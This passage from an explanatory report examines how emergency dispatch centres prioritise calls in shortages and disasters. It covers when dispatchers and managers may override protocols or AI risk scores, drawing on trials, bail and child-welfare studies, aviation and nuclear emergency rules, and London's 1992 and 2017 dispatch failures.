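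Some services went further during COVID-19. In a paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), an ambulance service with severe staff shortages proposed a staged "no send" policy for less urgent patients and identified its green and yellow categories for further review. With any such policy, it is hard to know which of the less urgent codes can safely go without an ambulance.

### Which calls can wait

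The letter grade alone is a poor guide. *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out-of-Hospital Time Critical Interventions* (Levy, Crowe and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,715,612 responses by eight American ambulance systems between January 2021 and June 2023. Doctors representing the systems voted on which treatments and diagnoses were time-critical. A treatment counted as time-critical if a patient needed it within minutes to save life or maintain essential functions. The researchers then calculated how often each combination of complaint and grade led to a time-critical treatment or diagnosis.

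One proposed standard classed a combination as safe to hold if fewer than 1% of patients received time-critical treatment from the crew and fewer than 5% had a time-critical outcome in the emergency department. A figure above 10% on either measure made it unsafe. Of the 162 combinations common enough to assess, 30 were safe, 72 were unsafe, and 60 fell in between. Holding all the safe ones would remove only about 8% of responses from the immediate queue.

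| Complaint | Grade | Time-critical treatment by crew | Time-critical hospital outcome | Proposed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic reaction, sting or bite | Alpha | 7.6% | 36.6% | Unsafe |
| Unconsciousness or fainting | Alpha | 1.5% | 10.2% | Unsafe |
| Abdominal pain | Charlie | 0.7% | 1.2% | Safe |
| Abdominal pain | Bravo | 0.3% | 2.5% | Safe |
| Carbon monoxide, inhalation or hazardous material | Bravo | 0.9% | 0.3% | Safe |

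A manager who held every Alpha call and sent ambulances to every Charlie call would therefore leave people with allergic reactions waiting while crews drove to people with stomach aches. Some of the low grades that came out as unsafe are less worrying because they were transfers between medical facilities, where staff may be able to look after the patient in the meantime.

The hospital percentages appear to use different denominators. For the allergic reactions, Levy and colleagues divided by the number of patients whose hospital outcome they knew. For the codes in the table classed as safe, the published figures match a division by all responses, including patients whose outcome was unknown (232 of 19,912 for Charlie abdominal pain, for example). Across the whole study, the researchers had outcomes for about 44% of the patients whom ambulances took to hospital. If that share applied to abdominal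 pain, the Charlie figure would rise from 1.2% to about 3%, still below the limit, and the Bravo figure would rise from 2.5% to about 6.5%, above the limit.

The carbon monoxide result shows why a list like this needs rechecking in a disaster. It comes from 339 responses over two and a half ordinary years, and after an ice storm the same code could be among the worst to hold. The researchers also studied what patients turned out to need. They did not test what happened when a service deliberately kept patients waiting, and holding a code for four hours can be dangerous even if holding it for 20 minutes is safe.

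Instead of holding the call, a service may also be able to send a crew with only basic training, which would keep the advanced crew free and still get someone to the patient. For Bravo bleeding calls, a basic crew could have met the need in 82% of the cases that required time-critical treatment.

### Scores and appeals in hospitals

Hospitals have a more formal system for the worst shortages, called *crisis standards of care*. These rules apply when a hospital cannot give everyone the usual treatment, for instance because it has too few ventilators. A triage officer, normally a senior clinician who is not treating the patients, ranks them with the help of a score such as SOFA, which grades how badly the major organs are failing. UCSF Health's *Crisis Standards of Care* provides for triage officers and teams, a review committee, appeals, automatic review and continual reassessment of the crisis.

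A doctor who thinks the triage score is wrong for her patient can appeal it instead of settling the disagreement alone at the bedside. Appeals suit decisions that can wait an hour or that staff will revisit. Many American ventilator plans, for example, reassess each patient after two days, again after five, and every two days after that. There is no time for an appeal when deciding which of two callers gets the next ambulance.

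Starting the process also requires higher authority. CDPHE's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2018), the Colorado health department's plan, allows named officials, including the department's executive director, to activate it only after the governor has declared a public health emergency. Still, formal arrangements do not always reach the people who need them. ASPR TRACIE's *Template Hospital CSC Resource Allocation Annex*, a model plan from the US federal government, notes that many providers had to make allocation decisions without clinical or institutional support.

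### How pilots and reactor operators may break the rules

Aviation and nuclear power have had legal rules for departing from procedure in an emergency for decades. Both fields have had to decide how much freedom to give the person at the controls, though neither ranks patients.

Under the US aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the rules for flying "to the extent required to meet that emergency", but must send a written report afterwards if the head of the aviation authority asks for one. Under FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance must notify controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance,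 because controllers are keeping other aircraft out of the way.

The nuclear rule is stricter. In an emergency, paragraph (x) of 10 CFR 50.54 (eCFR) allows a plant to take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator or someone of higher authority must approve the action first. The plant must then notify the regulator within one hour, according to eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. While the event lasts, it must also report how well the measures worked and any plant behaviour that staff do not understand.

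The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes to Permit Utilities to Take Certain Emergency Actions* (1982) explains the reason for the proposal. Until then, plants could not depart from their licences under any circumstances, and operators were reluctant to try. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, staff needed to isolate certain tanks to keep nitrogen out of the reactor core, but the technical specifications prohibited it because nobody had foreseen the situation when writing them.

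The commission expected plants to use the new freedom rarely, and never when there was time to amend the licence. It promised to review each use but to take enforcement action only if the plant had acted unreasonably in the circumstances. It also admitted that the proposal gave little guidance on recognising a qualifying situation, and asked for comments on that. Regulators have nevertheless carried the test almost word for word into the rules for newer reactors, as eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* shows.

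Both rules name who may decide, require the departure to be necessary and impose a duty to report. An emergency service could adopt all three, but its dispatch policy also has to provide for patients whose help is delayed by an override, which neither rule does. A pilot who breaks a rule is usually trying to protect everyone on board, whereas a dispatcher who moves one patient up makes another wait.

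### A procedure in nine steps

The procedure below combines rules from dispatch, ambulance surge plans, aviation and nuclear power. No service is known to have tested it as a whole.

| Step | What staff do | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Identify a call, or a class of calls, that the present priority will not serve adequately | Braunschweiger for single calls, Kern County Public Health for numerical triggers |
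| 2. Check | Correct any wrong answer, and look for a permitted action that would do as well | Clawson, and the nuclear rule in the eCFR |
| 3. Decide | Get the decision from a person whom the policy authorises | Braunschweiger, SECAmb |
| 4. Announce | Tell everyone whose work the change affects | FAA |
| 5. Carry out | Change no more than the problem requires, and check on displaced cases | East of England Ambulance Service and the aviation rule in the eCFR; the check on displaced cases is an addition |
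| 6. Record | Enter the reason and mark the case as an override | Braunschweiger |
| 7. Set an expiry | Fix a condition and a latest time at which the change ends | SCAS for the condition; the latest time is an addition |
| 8. Review | Judge the decision by what staff knew when they made it | Journal of Emergency Dispatch, Monterey County EMS Agency |
| 9. Restore | Return to the normal ranking and tell whoever authorised the change | SCAS, Barrus |

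For a single urgent call, the first five steps may take ten seconds, and the call-taker will write down her reason after the ambulance has left. A rule change needs more care. Suppose a river floods an electricity substation at 19:10 and cuts off the eastern half of a town. By 19:40 three people have called because their home oxygen machines have stopped. They are breathing comfortably from spare cylinders, so their answers produce an Alpha code, but one has only an hour's supply left. The call-taker raises that call's priority herself, as her centre's policy allows, and tells the supervisor.

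The supervisor notices that more such calls are likely. She checks that the answers are correct and asks whether the oxygen supplier could deliver cylinders instead of sending an ambulance, but a flooded road blocks the route from the supplier's depot. At 19:50 the on-call medical director decides to raise the priority to Charlie for anyone in the eastern half who depends on home oxygen and has less than two hours' supply. People with a full night's supply stay at Alpha. The order ends when the power returns or at midnight, whichever comes first, and extending it requires a new decision.

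The supervisor announces this to the call-takers, the dispatchers, the tactical commander and the hospital. Nobody asked the earlier callers how much oxygen they had left, so staff search the queue, ring them back and move two of them up. Five other people, including a 78-year-old woman who has fallen, now have to wait longer, and a nurse calls them to check whether anyone has got worse. The supervisor records the wording of the order, the time and the doctor's name, and call-takers enter the reason on each call they move up.

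At 21:30 she briefly reviews the situation. Crews have reached nine of the patients, and seven were short of oxygen. The other two had misread their gauges and had enough to last until morning. She keeps the order but has call-takers ask for the gauge reading. A fuller review can wait until the following week.

The power comes back at 22:40, and the duty manager lifts the order and tells the medical director. Two callers are still waiting at Charlie. One has a working machine again, so his call returns to Alpha. The other's machine is under water, so the call-taker keeps him at Charlie with a single-case override. Switching off the rule only for new calls would have left the first man at a priority he no longer needed, and lowering both calls automatically would have taken that priority away from the second man, who still needed it.

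### Overriding an AI tool

ProQA's override works because the software has a code that can be changed, a place to enter the new one and a mark that stays in the record. An AI tool that displays a warning or a risk score may have none of these. Fahri Gürcan, a technical specialist in Turkey's national emergency call system, wants AI to detect signs of danger in a call and show them to the call-taker as cues, leaving the decision to her. His guest article for the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), *Operational challenges of large-scale emergency call systems* (2026), also suggests that AI could help separate high-risk calls from low-priority or repetitive ones and route calls by language, expertise and workload.

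The article states a principle but does not cover what a call-taker should do when she disagrees with a cue, whether she needs approval, or how anyone would later find out that she ignored it. CISA's description of AI as decision support, mentioned earlier, leaves much the same questions for the centre to answer. A centre buying such a tool should check the current standards of NENA, APCO and its national regulator, and fill any remaining gaps in its own policy before the tool goes live. It should also ask the vendor whether staff can mark a disagreement on the screen, because otherwise the record won't show whether a call-taker ignored a correct warning or overruled a false one.

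### Is a second person's approval worth the wait?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule requires a senior operator to approve the action beforehand. In 1982 one commissioner, Gilinsky, argued with good reason that ordinary operators had no training in why the technical specifications mattered. But the commission refused to require its own staff's agreement as well, because it thought this would shift responsibility for safety away from the plant, possibly to people unqualified to judge. Its draft guidance, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), added that a senior manager who makes the decision does not need a licensed operator's agreement, though a plant may choose to require it.

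A dispatch supervisor usually knows less about the patient than the call-taker does but more about who else is waiting. Whether requiring her approval for overrides helps depends on how long approval takes and how often overrides are wrong. Suppose call-takers make 100 overrides, 70 right and 30 wrong. Each right one gets help to the more urgent patient 12 minutes sooner, and each wrong one 12 minutes later. The supervisor stops half of the wrong ones and, by mistake, a tenth of the right ones.

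- Stopping 15 wrong overrides saves 15 × 12 = 180 minutes.
- Stopping 7 right overrides loses 7 × 12 = 84 minutes.
- The other 63 right overrides go ahead, each delayed by the time that approval takes.

Approval is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than (180 − 84) ÷ 63 minutes, or about a minute and a half. A supervisor at the next desk could respond that quickly unless they were on the phone to the hospital. A centre could instead let the call-taker act at once and have the supervisor check a minute later, when the ambulance has not gone far and can still turn round.

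Two people should approve a rule change unless the second is impossible to reach. If an order will cover 80 calls over ten hours, fewer than one call, on average, will come in during the five minutes a second person needs to read it. A mistake in the order could give all 80 the wrong priority.

For single calls, the result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If only 10 of the 100 overrides were wrong, the same supervisor would save 60 minutes by stopping five of the wrong ones but lose 108 minutes by stopping nine correct ones. Her approval would then do more harm than good even if it took no time.

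## Do people's overrides improve the priorities?

Whether staff should be allowed to override a ranking, and whether they should have to ask first, both depend on how often they are right. The best figures come from MADLAD, a Swedish trial of risk scores whose results Spangler, Morelli and colleagues published in *PLOS Medicine* in March 2026. When dispatchers went against the model, they sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient less often than the model would have. But the trial left out the situations in which dispatchers had the best reasons to disagree, and workers on an American child-welfare hotline did correct for many wrong scores.

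### One free ambulance and two people waiting

The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024 at two dispatch centres in central Sweden, which together serve about 500,000 people with 32 ambulances at peak hours. Nurses answer the calls and a dispatcher assigns the ambulances. The trial studied shortages, when at least two patients were waiting for the next free ambulance. These shortages involved only patients to whom a nurse had given a low priority, because the centres usually keep an ambulance in reserve for urgent calls. All the patients were adults, and their median age was 77.

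When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients in the software, which randomly assigned that shortage of ambulances to one of two groups. In 660 of the 1,245 shortages, the dispatcher saw which patient had the highest risk score. In the other 585, the software calculated the scores but hid them. In both groups, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls before choosing a patient. According to Veeva Systems' copy of the trial's registry entry, the researchers encouraged staff to follow the ranking but did not require them to.

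The researchers judged the choices using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which combines measurements such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness into one number that is higher for sicker patients. Crews took the measurements when they arrived. The researchers counted a choice as right if nobody left waiting had a higher score than the patient who got the first ambulance.

| How the first ambulance was assigned | Right choices |
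|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| By staff who did not see the risk score | 62.5% |
| By staff who saw it | 68.3% |
| Always to the patient with the highest risk score (estimated after the trial) | 72.2% |

Seeing the risk score multiplied the odds of a right choice by 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). The data are therefore compatible with anything from no benefit to more than twice the estimated benefit. Some of the crews' measurements were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with a statistical method that uses random numbers. They found that changing the random number generator's starting point could change whether the main result was statistically significant. They had planned to study 1,500 shortages but stopped early because the trial had to go into a doctoral thesis.

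The improvement is small, but the nurses themselves do only slightly better than chance. It is hard to tell over the telephone which of two low-priority patients is sicker.

### What happened when staff disagreed with the model

Staff who saw the risk score followed it in 80.9% of shortages. Had they always followed it, they would have been right 3.9 percentage points more often (72.2% instead of 68.3%). That whole difference comes from the 19.1% of shortages in which they chose someone else, so the gap within those shortages is

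3.9 ÷ 19.1 = 0.20

When staff overrode the model's choice of patient during a shortage, they were right about 20 percentage points less often than the model. They overrode it about 126 times and made about 26 fewer right choices than if they had followed it.

This figure comes from an analysis the researchers added after the trial, and with only 126 overrides it could easily be ten points too high or too low. The timing of the measurements may also have favoured the model. A patient whom staff passed over waited longer for a crew. If she got worse while waiting, her NEWS would make the override look like a mistake, even if she had been the less sick of the two patients when the dispatcher chose.

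Seeing the score made staff disagree with the model less often, but apparently not more selectively. Staff who did not see it chose someone other than the model's patient 46.0% of the time. If following the model would have produced 72.2% right choices in that group too, the gap between the model and staff where they differed was 9.7 ÷ 46.0, or about 21 points, almost the same as in the group that saw the score. The gap should have been smaller in the group that saw the score if staff had used it to drop their weaker objections and keep their stronger ones. Staff also did not seem to learn from the model, since their choices without the score were no better at the end of the four years than at the beginning.

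Most of these overrides were probably disagreements about how sick a patient was. The researchers had told dispatchers to exclude any shortage in which the patients' locations or the conditions at the scene would decide who went first, such as when a patient was lying outside in freezing weather. The remaining disagreements were based on much the same information as the score. The model also used words from the nurses' typed notes, so a nurse who argued for a patient because of something she had typed may have been counting that information twice.

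Some overrides may also have been reasonable choices that the outcome measure counted as wrong. NEWS depends on vital signs, so an old man with a broken hip can score low while in terrible pain. The model tended to give higher priority than the dispatchers did to patients with breathing difficulty, infection or fever, who are likely to have abnormal vital signs. On a second measure, which covered treatment by the crew, urgent transport, hospital admission and death, staff with the score again did better than staff without it, by 69.6% to 63.0%. This is only mildly reassuring, because the developers had trained the model to predict those same outcomes.

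### Showing how sure the model was

The screen also showed the model's confidence, with a red marker for high and an orange one for low. The model's patient was the right choice in 78.5% of red cases and 67.4% of orange ones, so a dispatcher who used the colours well would have overridden red markers less often. But staff followed the model in 81.7% of red cases and 80.3% of orange ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

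Spangler and colleagues then estimated how a mixed rule would perform if the model decided the red cases and staff decided the orange ones. Under this rule, 71.8% of choices would have been right, nearly as many as when following the model every time. Almost all the harm from overriding therefore came from the red cases. The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages and may be off by a few.

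| Model's confidence | Shortages | Overrides | Right choices lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (red) | 284 | 52 | 23 |
| Low (orange) | 376 | 74 | 3 |
| All | 660 | 126 | 26 |

The staff's overrides were about as accurate as the model's ranking in orange cases, but were right about 44 percentage points less often in red cases. Fifty-two overrides are a small basis for a policy, but the pattern suggests that a centre could leave orange cases to its staff with little loss of accuracy and ask for a stated reason before anyone overrides a red one. Nobody seems to have tried this on live calls.

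*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people, algorithms and the two together. Showing people the algorithm's confidence made no significant difference to how well the combination performed, and neither did showing them an explanation. This is a little discouraging for the Welsh dispatch staff who wanted software to show its reasoning, although few of the experiments are likely to have resembled their work.

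### Faster decisions and second attempts

Staff who saw the score also decided faster. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the score and 202 seconds without it. The chosen patient's median total wait for dispatch was 29 minutes with the score and 32 minutes without it. The researchers had not planned to compare these times, but a quicker decision helps even if the choice is no better.

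Some staff seem to have made a second draw in the hope of getting the score. Pressing the button again for the same patients put them in the same group, but adding another patient could produce a new draw. The researchers discarded 350 draws, nearly all because staff had made another one involving the same patients before any ambulance left. Of these, 200 had put patients in the group without the score, which is more than chance would readily explain. Repeated draws may also account for part of the time saving, because the clock started at the last draw, when a dispatcher on a second attempt had already spent some time thinking about the patients.

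Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, rated the trial at high risk of bias. Repeated draws could have changed which shortages ended up in each group, so they matter for the comparison between the groups, but much less for the 20-point gap, which compares two possible choices among the same patients.

### Alerts that are usually false

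Lee and colleagues found only one other randomised trial of AI in ambulance dispatch. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that analysed live emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher to likely cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when the alert appeared and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when the software suppressed it. The difference was not statistically significant, and dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest either way.

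The dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests with an alert on the screen. However, 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts shown to dispatchers (82%) were false, so a dispatcher who ignored an alert because nothing else in the call suggested an arrest was usually correct.

The share of false alerts was high mainly because cardiac arrests are rare. Of the 169,049 calls the model analysed, 1,110 concerned an arrest. It detected 85% of these, or about 940, and wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the other calls, but that was still about 4,400 calls. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since the trial began in 2018, so a current model might do much better. It would still need a very low error rate on ordinary calls for most of its alerts to be correct.

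Missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than sending an ambulance needlessly, so how often dispatchers are right is a poor measure of their overrides. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that heeding every alert would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. The other false alerts would have changed little, because those patients were already getting a full emergency response. Many services would accept this on an ordinary day, but during a disaster some of the extra journeys would keep other seriously ill people waiting.

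The Swedish dispatchers did not face this trade-off. They had one ambulance and had to send it to someone, so following the model did not add a journey.

### Upgrades in London

The 2007 London study that Braunschweiger cites in his advice on ProQA used a year of ambulance records to examine overrides of a scripted protocol. It compared patients whom dispatchers had raised from Charlie to Delta with patients they had left at Charlie. If dispatchers could sense danger that the protocol missed, the raised patients should have turned out sicker. The study found no significant difference and concluded that dispatchers cannot accurately perceive when a patient needs more than the protocol indicates.

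The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The odds ratio for emergency transport to hospital was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 2.33, so the odds in one group could have been a third of those in the other, or more than double. For cardiac arrest, the interval ran from 0 to 41, which rules out almost nothing. Clawson, who created the protocol, and his co-authors also had ties to the academy that maintains it. They may be right about dispatchers, but a study this small could easily have missed a real skill.

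A dispatcher's impression may also help by getting an ambulance moving sooner. Weiser, van Tulder and colleagues (2013) reported from a randomised trial that adding the dispatcher's impression to the same protocol shortened dispatch times in cardiac arrest.

### When the algorithm has lost the facts

The most encouraging evidence about overrides comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving them risk scores from 1 to 20, calculated from government records about the family. It later discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history, which made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and examined how the workers had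 responded to the wrong ones.

The workers did well when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The home visits mostly supported their decisions. More than half of the cases they investigated whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases in that range.

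Workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. When a score passed a certain level, the software labelled an investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with this label, and still investigated 57% of those that had it only because of the fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could open the same government records and see the history the model had missed, and that they had learned the job before there was a score. The study could not test either explanation, and the workers may never have noticed the errors. They may have just read the file and decided as they would have without a score. The result for families is the same, but in that case the protection depends on staff continuing to read files, which they may stop doing if the score is usually right.

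The contrast with Sweden fits the earlier distinction between good and poor grounds for an override. The Swedish model had sound inputs, and staff mostly disagreed with how it weighed them. In Allegheny County, staff had facts that the algorithm lacked. But De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the workers largely against the correctly calculated score, so their study did not establish that people could have improved on a properly working algorithm.

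### A few people are good at it

Some people may override well even when the algorithm works. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges in a large city on the US East Coast, who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases. By law, the judges had to release most defendants while limiting missed court dates and new arrests, both of which the researchers counted as misconduct.

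A strict judge sees less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that the only difference was whom they released. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimated this from the decisions of other judges who received similar cases more or less at random.

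About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The remaining 10%, about six judges, beat the algorithm.

Those six would have been hard to pick out in advance. They had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. But they differed from the others in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk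 defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

The weaker judges did poorly partly because they were inconsistent. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a model that researchers trained only to predict what judges would decide. Its decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges' own, presumably because it applied their standards consistently. Angelova and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the best judges outperformed models of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than the models of their decisions.

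If dispatchers resemble judges in this respect, a centre cannot decide whom to trust with overrides by seniority or number of overrides. It would have to find out what happened to the patients and tell the dispatchers. *Man and machine* notes that people in laboratory studies predicted considerably worse without immediate feedback, and a dispatcher may never learn how a call ended.

### Why another bail study found the opposite

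*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendations in only some cases. The judge disagreed with the algorithm in about 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation and about 25% after seeing it. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge.

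Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from what they measured, since an algorithm can rank people well and still set the threshold for bail in the wrong place. The Wisconsin algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. The algorithm therefore recommended bail more often for people who would have caused no trouble, and Ben-Michael and colleagues counted these cases as errors. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences in how often bail is required by holding the release rate fixed.

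A dispatcher with one ambulance and two patients only needs to know the order, so the method of Angelova and colleagues fits her situation better. A manager who decides how many waiting calls should get a fast response also needs to know where to set the cutoff, and the Wisconsin result is a warning to that manager. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer trial in Utah to assess the same algorithm and look for improvements.

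### Who does better alone?

More generally, the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that the benefit of combining people with an algorithm depends heavily on which is better alone. Differences were measured in standard deviations so that unlike tasks could be compared. People with an algorithm did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when they were better than the algorithm, but fell short of the algorithm by 0.54 when it was better. In more than 95% of the systems tested, a person made the final decision and could therefore override the algorithm.

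Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate algorithm for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the algorithm 73% and the two together 69%. People identifying birds from photographs were right 81% of the time alone, the algorithm 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The Swedish dispatchers' results are closer to those for hotel reviews, at 62.5% alone and 68.3% with a model that would have scored 72.2% on its own.

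The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and many used students or online workers. They varied so much that their average result is a weak guide to any one workplace. Still, they suggest that a dispatch centre should find out whether its staff or its model performs better alone before deciding how freely staff may override the model.

Whether overrides improve the priorities depends on the model. In the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, a model by Chin and colleagues was right in 75.0% of cases and dispatchers in 76.8%. A model by Wang and colleagues was right more often than call-centre specialists (60.8% against 47.6%), but it undertriaged slightly more patients (8.1% against 6.7%), which may be the more serious error. None of the 11 newly developed models in the review had been tested on independent data, such as data from another region, so a centre that buys one has little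 basis for assuming it will outperform local staff.

Human judgement can also be combined with the algorithm's instead of overriding it. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems, based on written case descriptions. Pooling their opinions gave more accurate diagnoses than people or AI alone, because the two made different mistakes. A dispatch centre could do this by having the nurse enter her own estimate of the risk before seeing the model's, then ranking patients by a combination of the two, although this would take time on every call.

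Software can also help earlier, by suggesting questions. In *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* (Fotland, Berge and colleagues, 2026), 22 Norwegian nurses handled the same 15 simulated cases before and after getting such a tool. Ratings of the medical quality of their calls rose from 6.83 to 7.16 out of 10, but their triage accuracy did not change significantly, even though the developers had trained the tool on those cases.

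### What a disaster would change

None of these studies tested overrides in a disaster, and none looked at emergency managers reordering evacuation zones or damage lists. The Swedish shortages were mild compared with a disaster. The dispatcher was usually choosing between two patients, had an ambulance in reserve for urgent calls and could ask the nurse who had taken each call. A dispatcher with 60 calls waiting in a disaster could not discuss them all with the nurses.

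A flood would also involve the kinds of situations that the Swedish dispatchers had to leave out of the trial. Blocked roads, unheated houses and whether a capable neighbour is present would affect many of the choices. Staff who know about these conditions should do better against the model than the 20-point gap suggests, though nobody has measured how much better.

The model might also get worse, because a disaster can change who calls and what their symptoms mean. In Sweden, its estimated lead was 9.7 points over unaided staff and 16.5 points over random choice. If staff remained as accurate as usual, the model would have to lose nearly 60% of its lead over random choice before they matched it. Spangler and colleagues monitored the model and retrained it early in the trial when they suspected a decline. They later found no steady loss of accuracy from month to month, but a disaster such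 as an ice storm could change the mix of callers suddenly.

Staff may also be less accurate than usual. The Allegheny County workers had time to open a family's records and remembered how to work without a score. A dispatcher hired after the model was introduced may never have ranked a queue without it. She may also have just taken a call from someone watching a relative drown. The weaker judges' reaction to a single violent case suggests that such a call could affect how she ranks the next ten calls.

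A centre could get a first estimate without waiting for a disaster by using calls from a past flood or heatwave. The model and the dispatchers would each rank the calls in groups, as they would have appeared in the queue, and the centre would compare both rankings with what the crews found. To test how well dispatchers rank patients in a crisis, the exercise would have to give them only the information known at the time, including which roads were closed, and run at something like the original pace.

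## What happens when the whole system has to be set aside?

When staff fall back to manual working, they have to record every call and find every vehicle by hand as well as set the priorities, so they handle fewer calls an hour than they did with the software. Whether they can cope depends largely on how fast calls come in.

### Two nights on paper

London's ambulance service lost its computer-aided dispatch system at 00:30 on New Year's Day 2017. According to London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), staff switched to a card index with the same triage system as the software, but this was much slower. The paper system could not keep up with New Year's Day demand, which regularly exceeds 2,500 calls between midnight and 6 am, compared with the usual 700 to 800. Neighbouring ambulance services were also too busy to help much,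 so London had calls redirected automatically to other emergency services, which answered and triaged 494 of them. The software was available again within 90 minutes, but staff needed another four hours to transfer the paper records and return to normal.

On 26 April, the service deliberately went back to paper overnight so that engineers could update the software. The update failed, and staff stayed on paper until 13:30. This time the service found no measurable delays in answering calls or sending ambulances, and it diverted no calls.

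These two nights give a rough idea of how much the paper system could handle. New Year's Day brought more than 400 calls an hour. On an ordinary day, the service averages about 235 an hour outside the small hours. The limit was probably between those rates, although it also helped that staff in April knew what was coming.

One patient who died on New Year's Day may have waited longer because of the manual dispatching and the number of calls. The call-taker had given the call the second-highest priority and stayed on the line, but no ambulance was immediately available. When the patient got worse, the call was raised to the highest priority and an ambulance arrived in 12 minutes. The service published its report before the inquest and did not say whether the delay had affected the outcome.

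A short outage can cause a long delay because the backlog outlasts it. Suppose a centre receives 60 calls an hour and can handle 75 with software but only 45 by hand. After two hours on paper, 30 calls are waiting. When the software returns, the centre can clear only 15 of them an hour while handling new calls, so it needs two more hours to catch up, and longer if the same people also have to type in the paper forms. Anyone who orders a fallback should also try to reduce the number of calls coming in. London, for example, sent some low-risk patients to the NHS telephone advice line.

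### London, October 1992

The best-known dispatch failure happened in London in the autumn of 1992. The fullest account of it is the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

Before the service had a computer system, a call-taker wrote the details of each call on a form and put it on a conveyor belt. A colleague at the other end picked out duplicates and passed each remaining form to the allocator for one of three divisions. The allocator chose an ambulance using notes about where each vehicle was. The whole process was supposed to take no more than three minutes.

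Managers wanted software to do nearly all of this. If it found an ambulance within 11 minutes of the patient, the call-taker could accept its proposal and send the crew. An allocator would choose the ambulance only when none was that close. To make good proposals, the software needed almost perfect information about where every vehicle was and whether it was free.

For months before the launch, staff used parts of the system alongside paper copies. Allocators could correct vehicle records by hand and override bad proposals. At 07:00 on 26 October, managers removed these safeguards. They rearranged the control room, separated allocators from radio operators, ended the use of paper, merged the three divisions into one and told staff to use only the software's allocations.

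The vehicle data became wrong when crews forgot to press a status button, pressed the buttons in the wrong order, drove through radio black spots, or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Early in the morning, there were few enough calls for staff to cope with the errors. As the day got busier, the software increasingly sent two ambulances to one patient or chose a distant ambulance when a nearer one was free. Each mistake left fewer vehicles for the next call, and the software took longer to search when the available vehicles were further away.

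Whenever something did not fit, such as a crew in the wrong vehicle, the software produced an exception message for staff to handle. Messages that nobody handled produced more messages. The growing list slowed the system down, and older messages and waiting calls scrolled off the top of the screen. At one point somebody cleared the whole exception queue to speed the system up, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. The inquiry thought staff would have been less likely to overlook these calls if they had been on paper.

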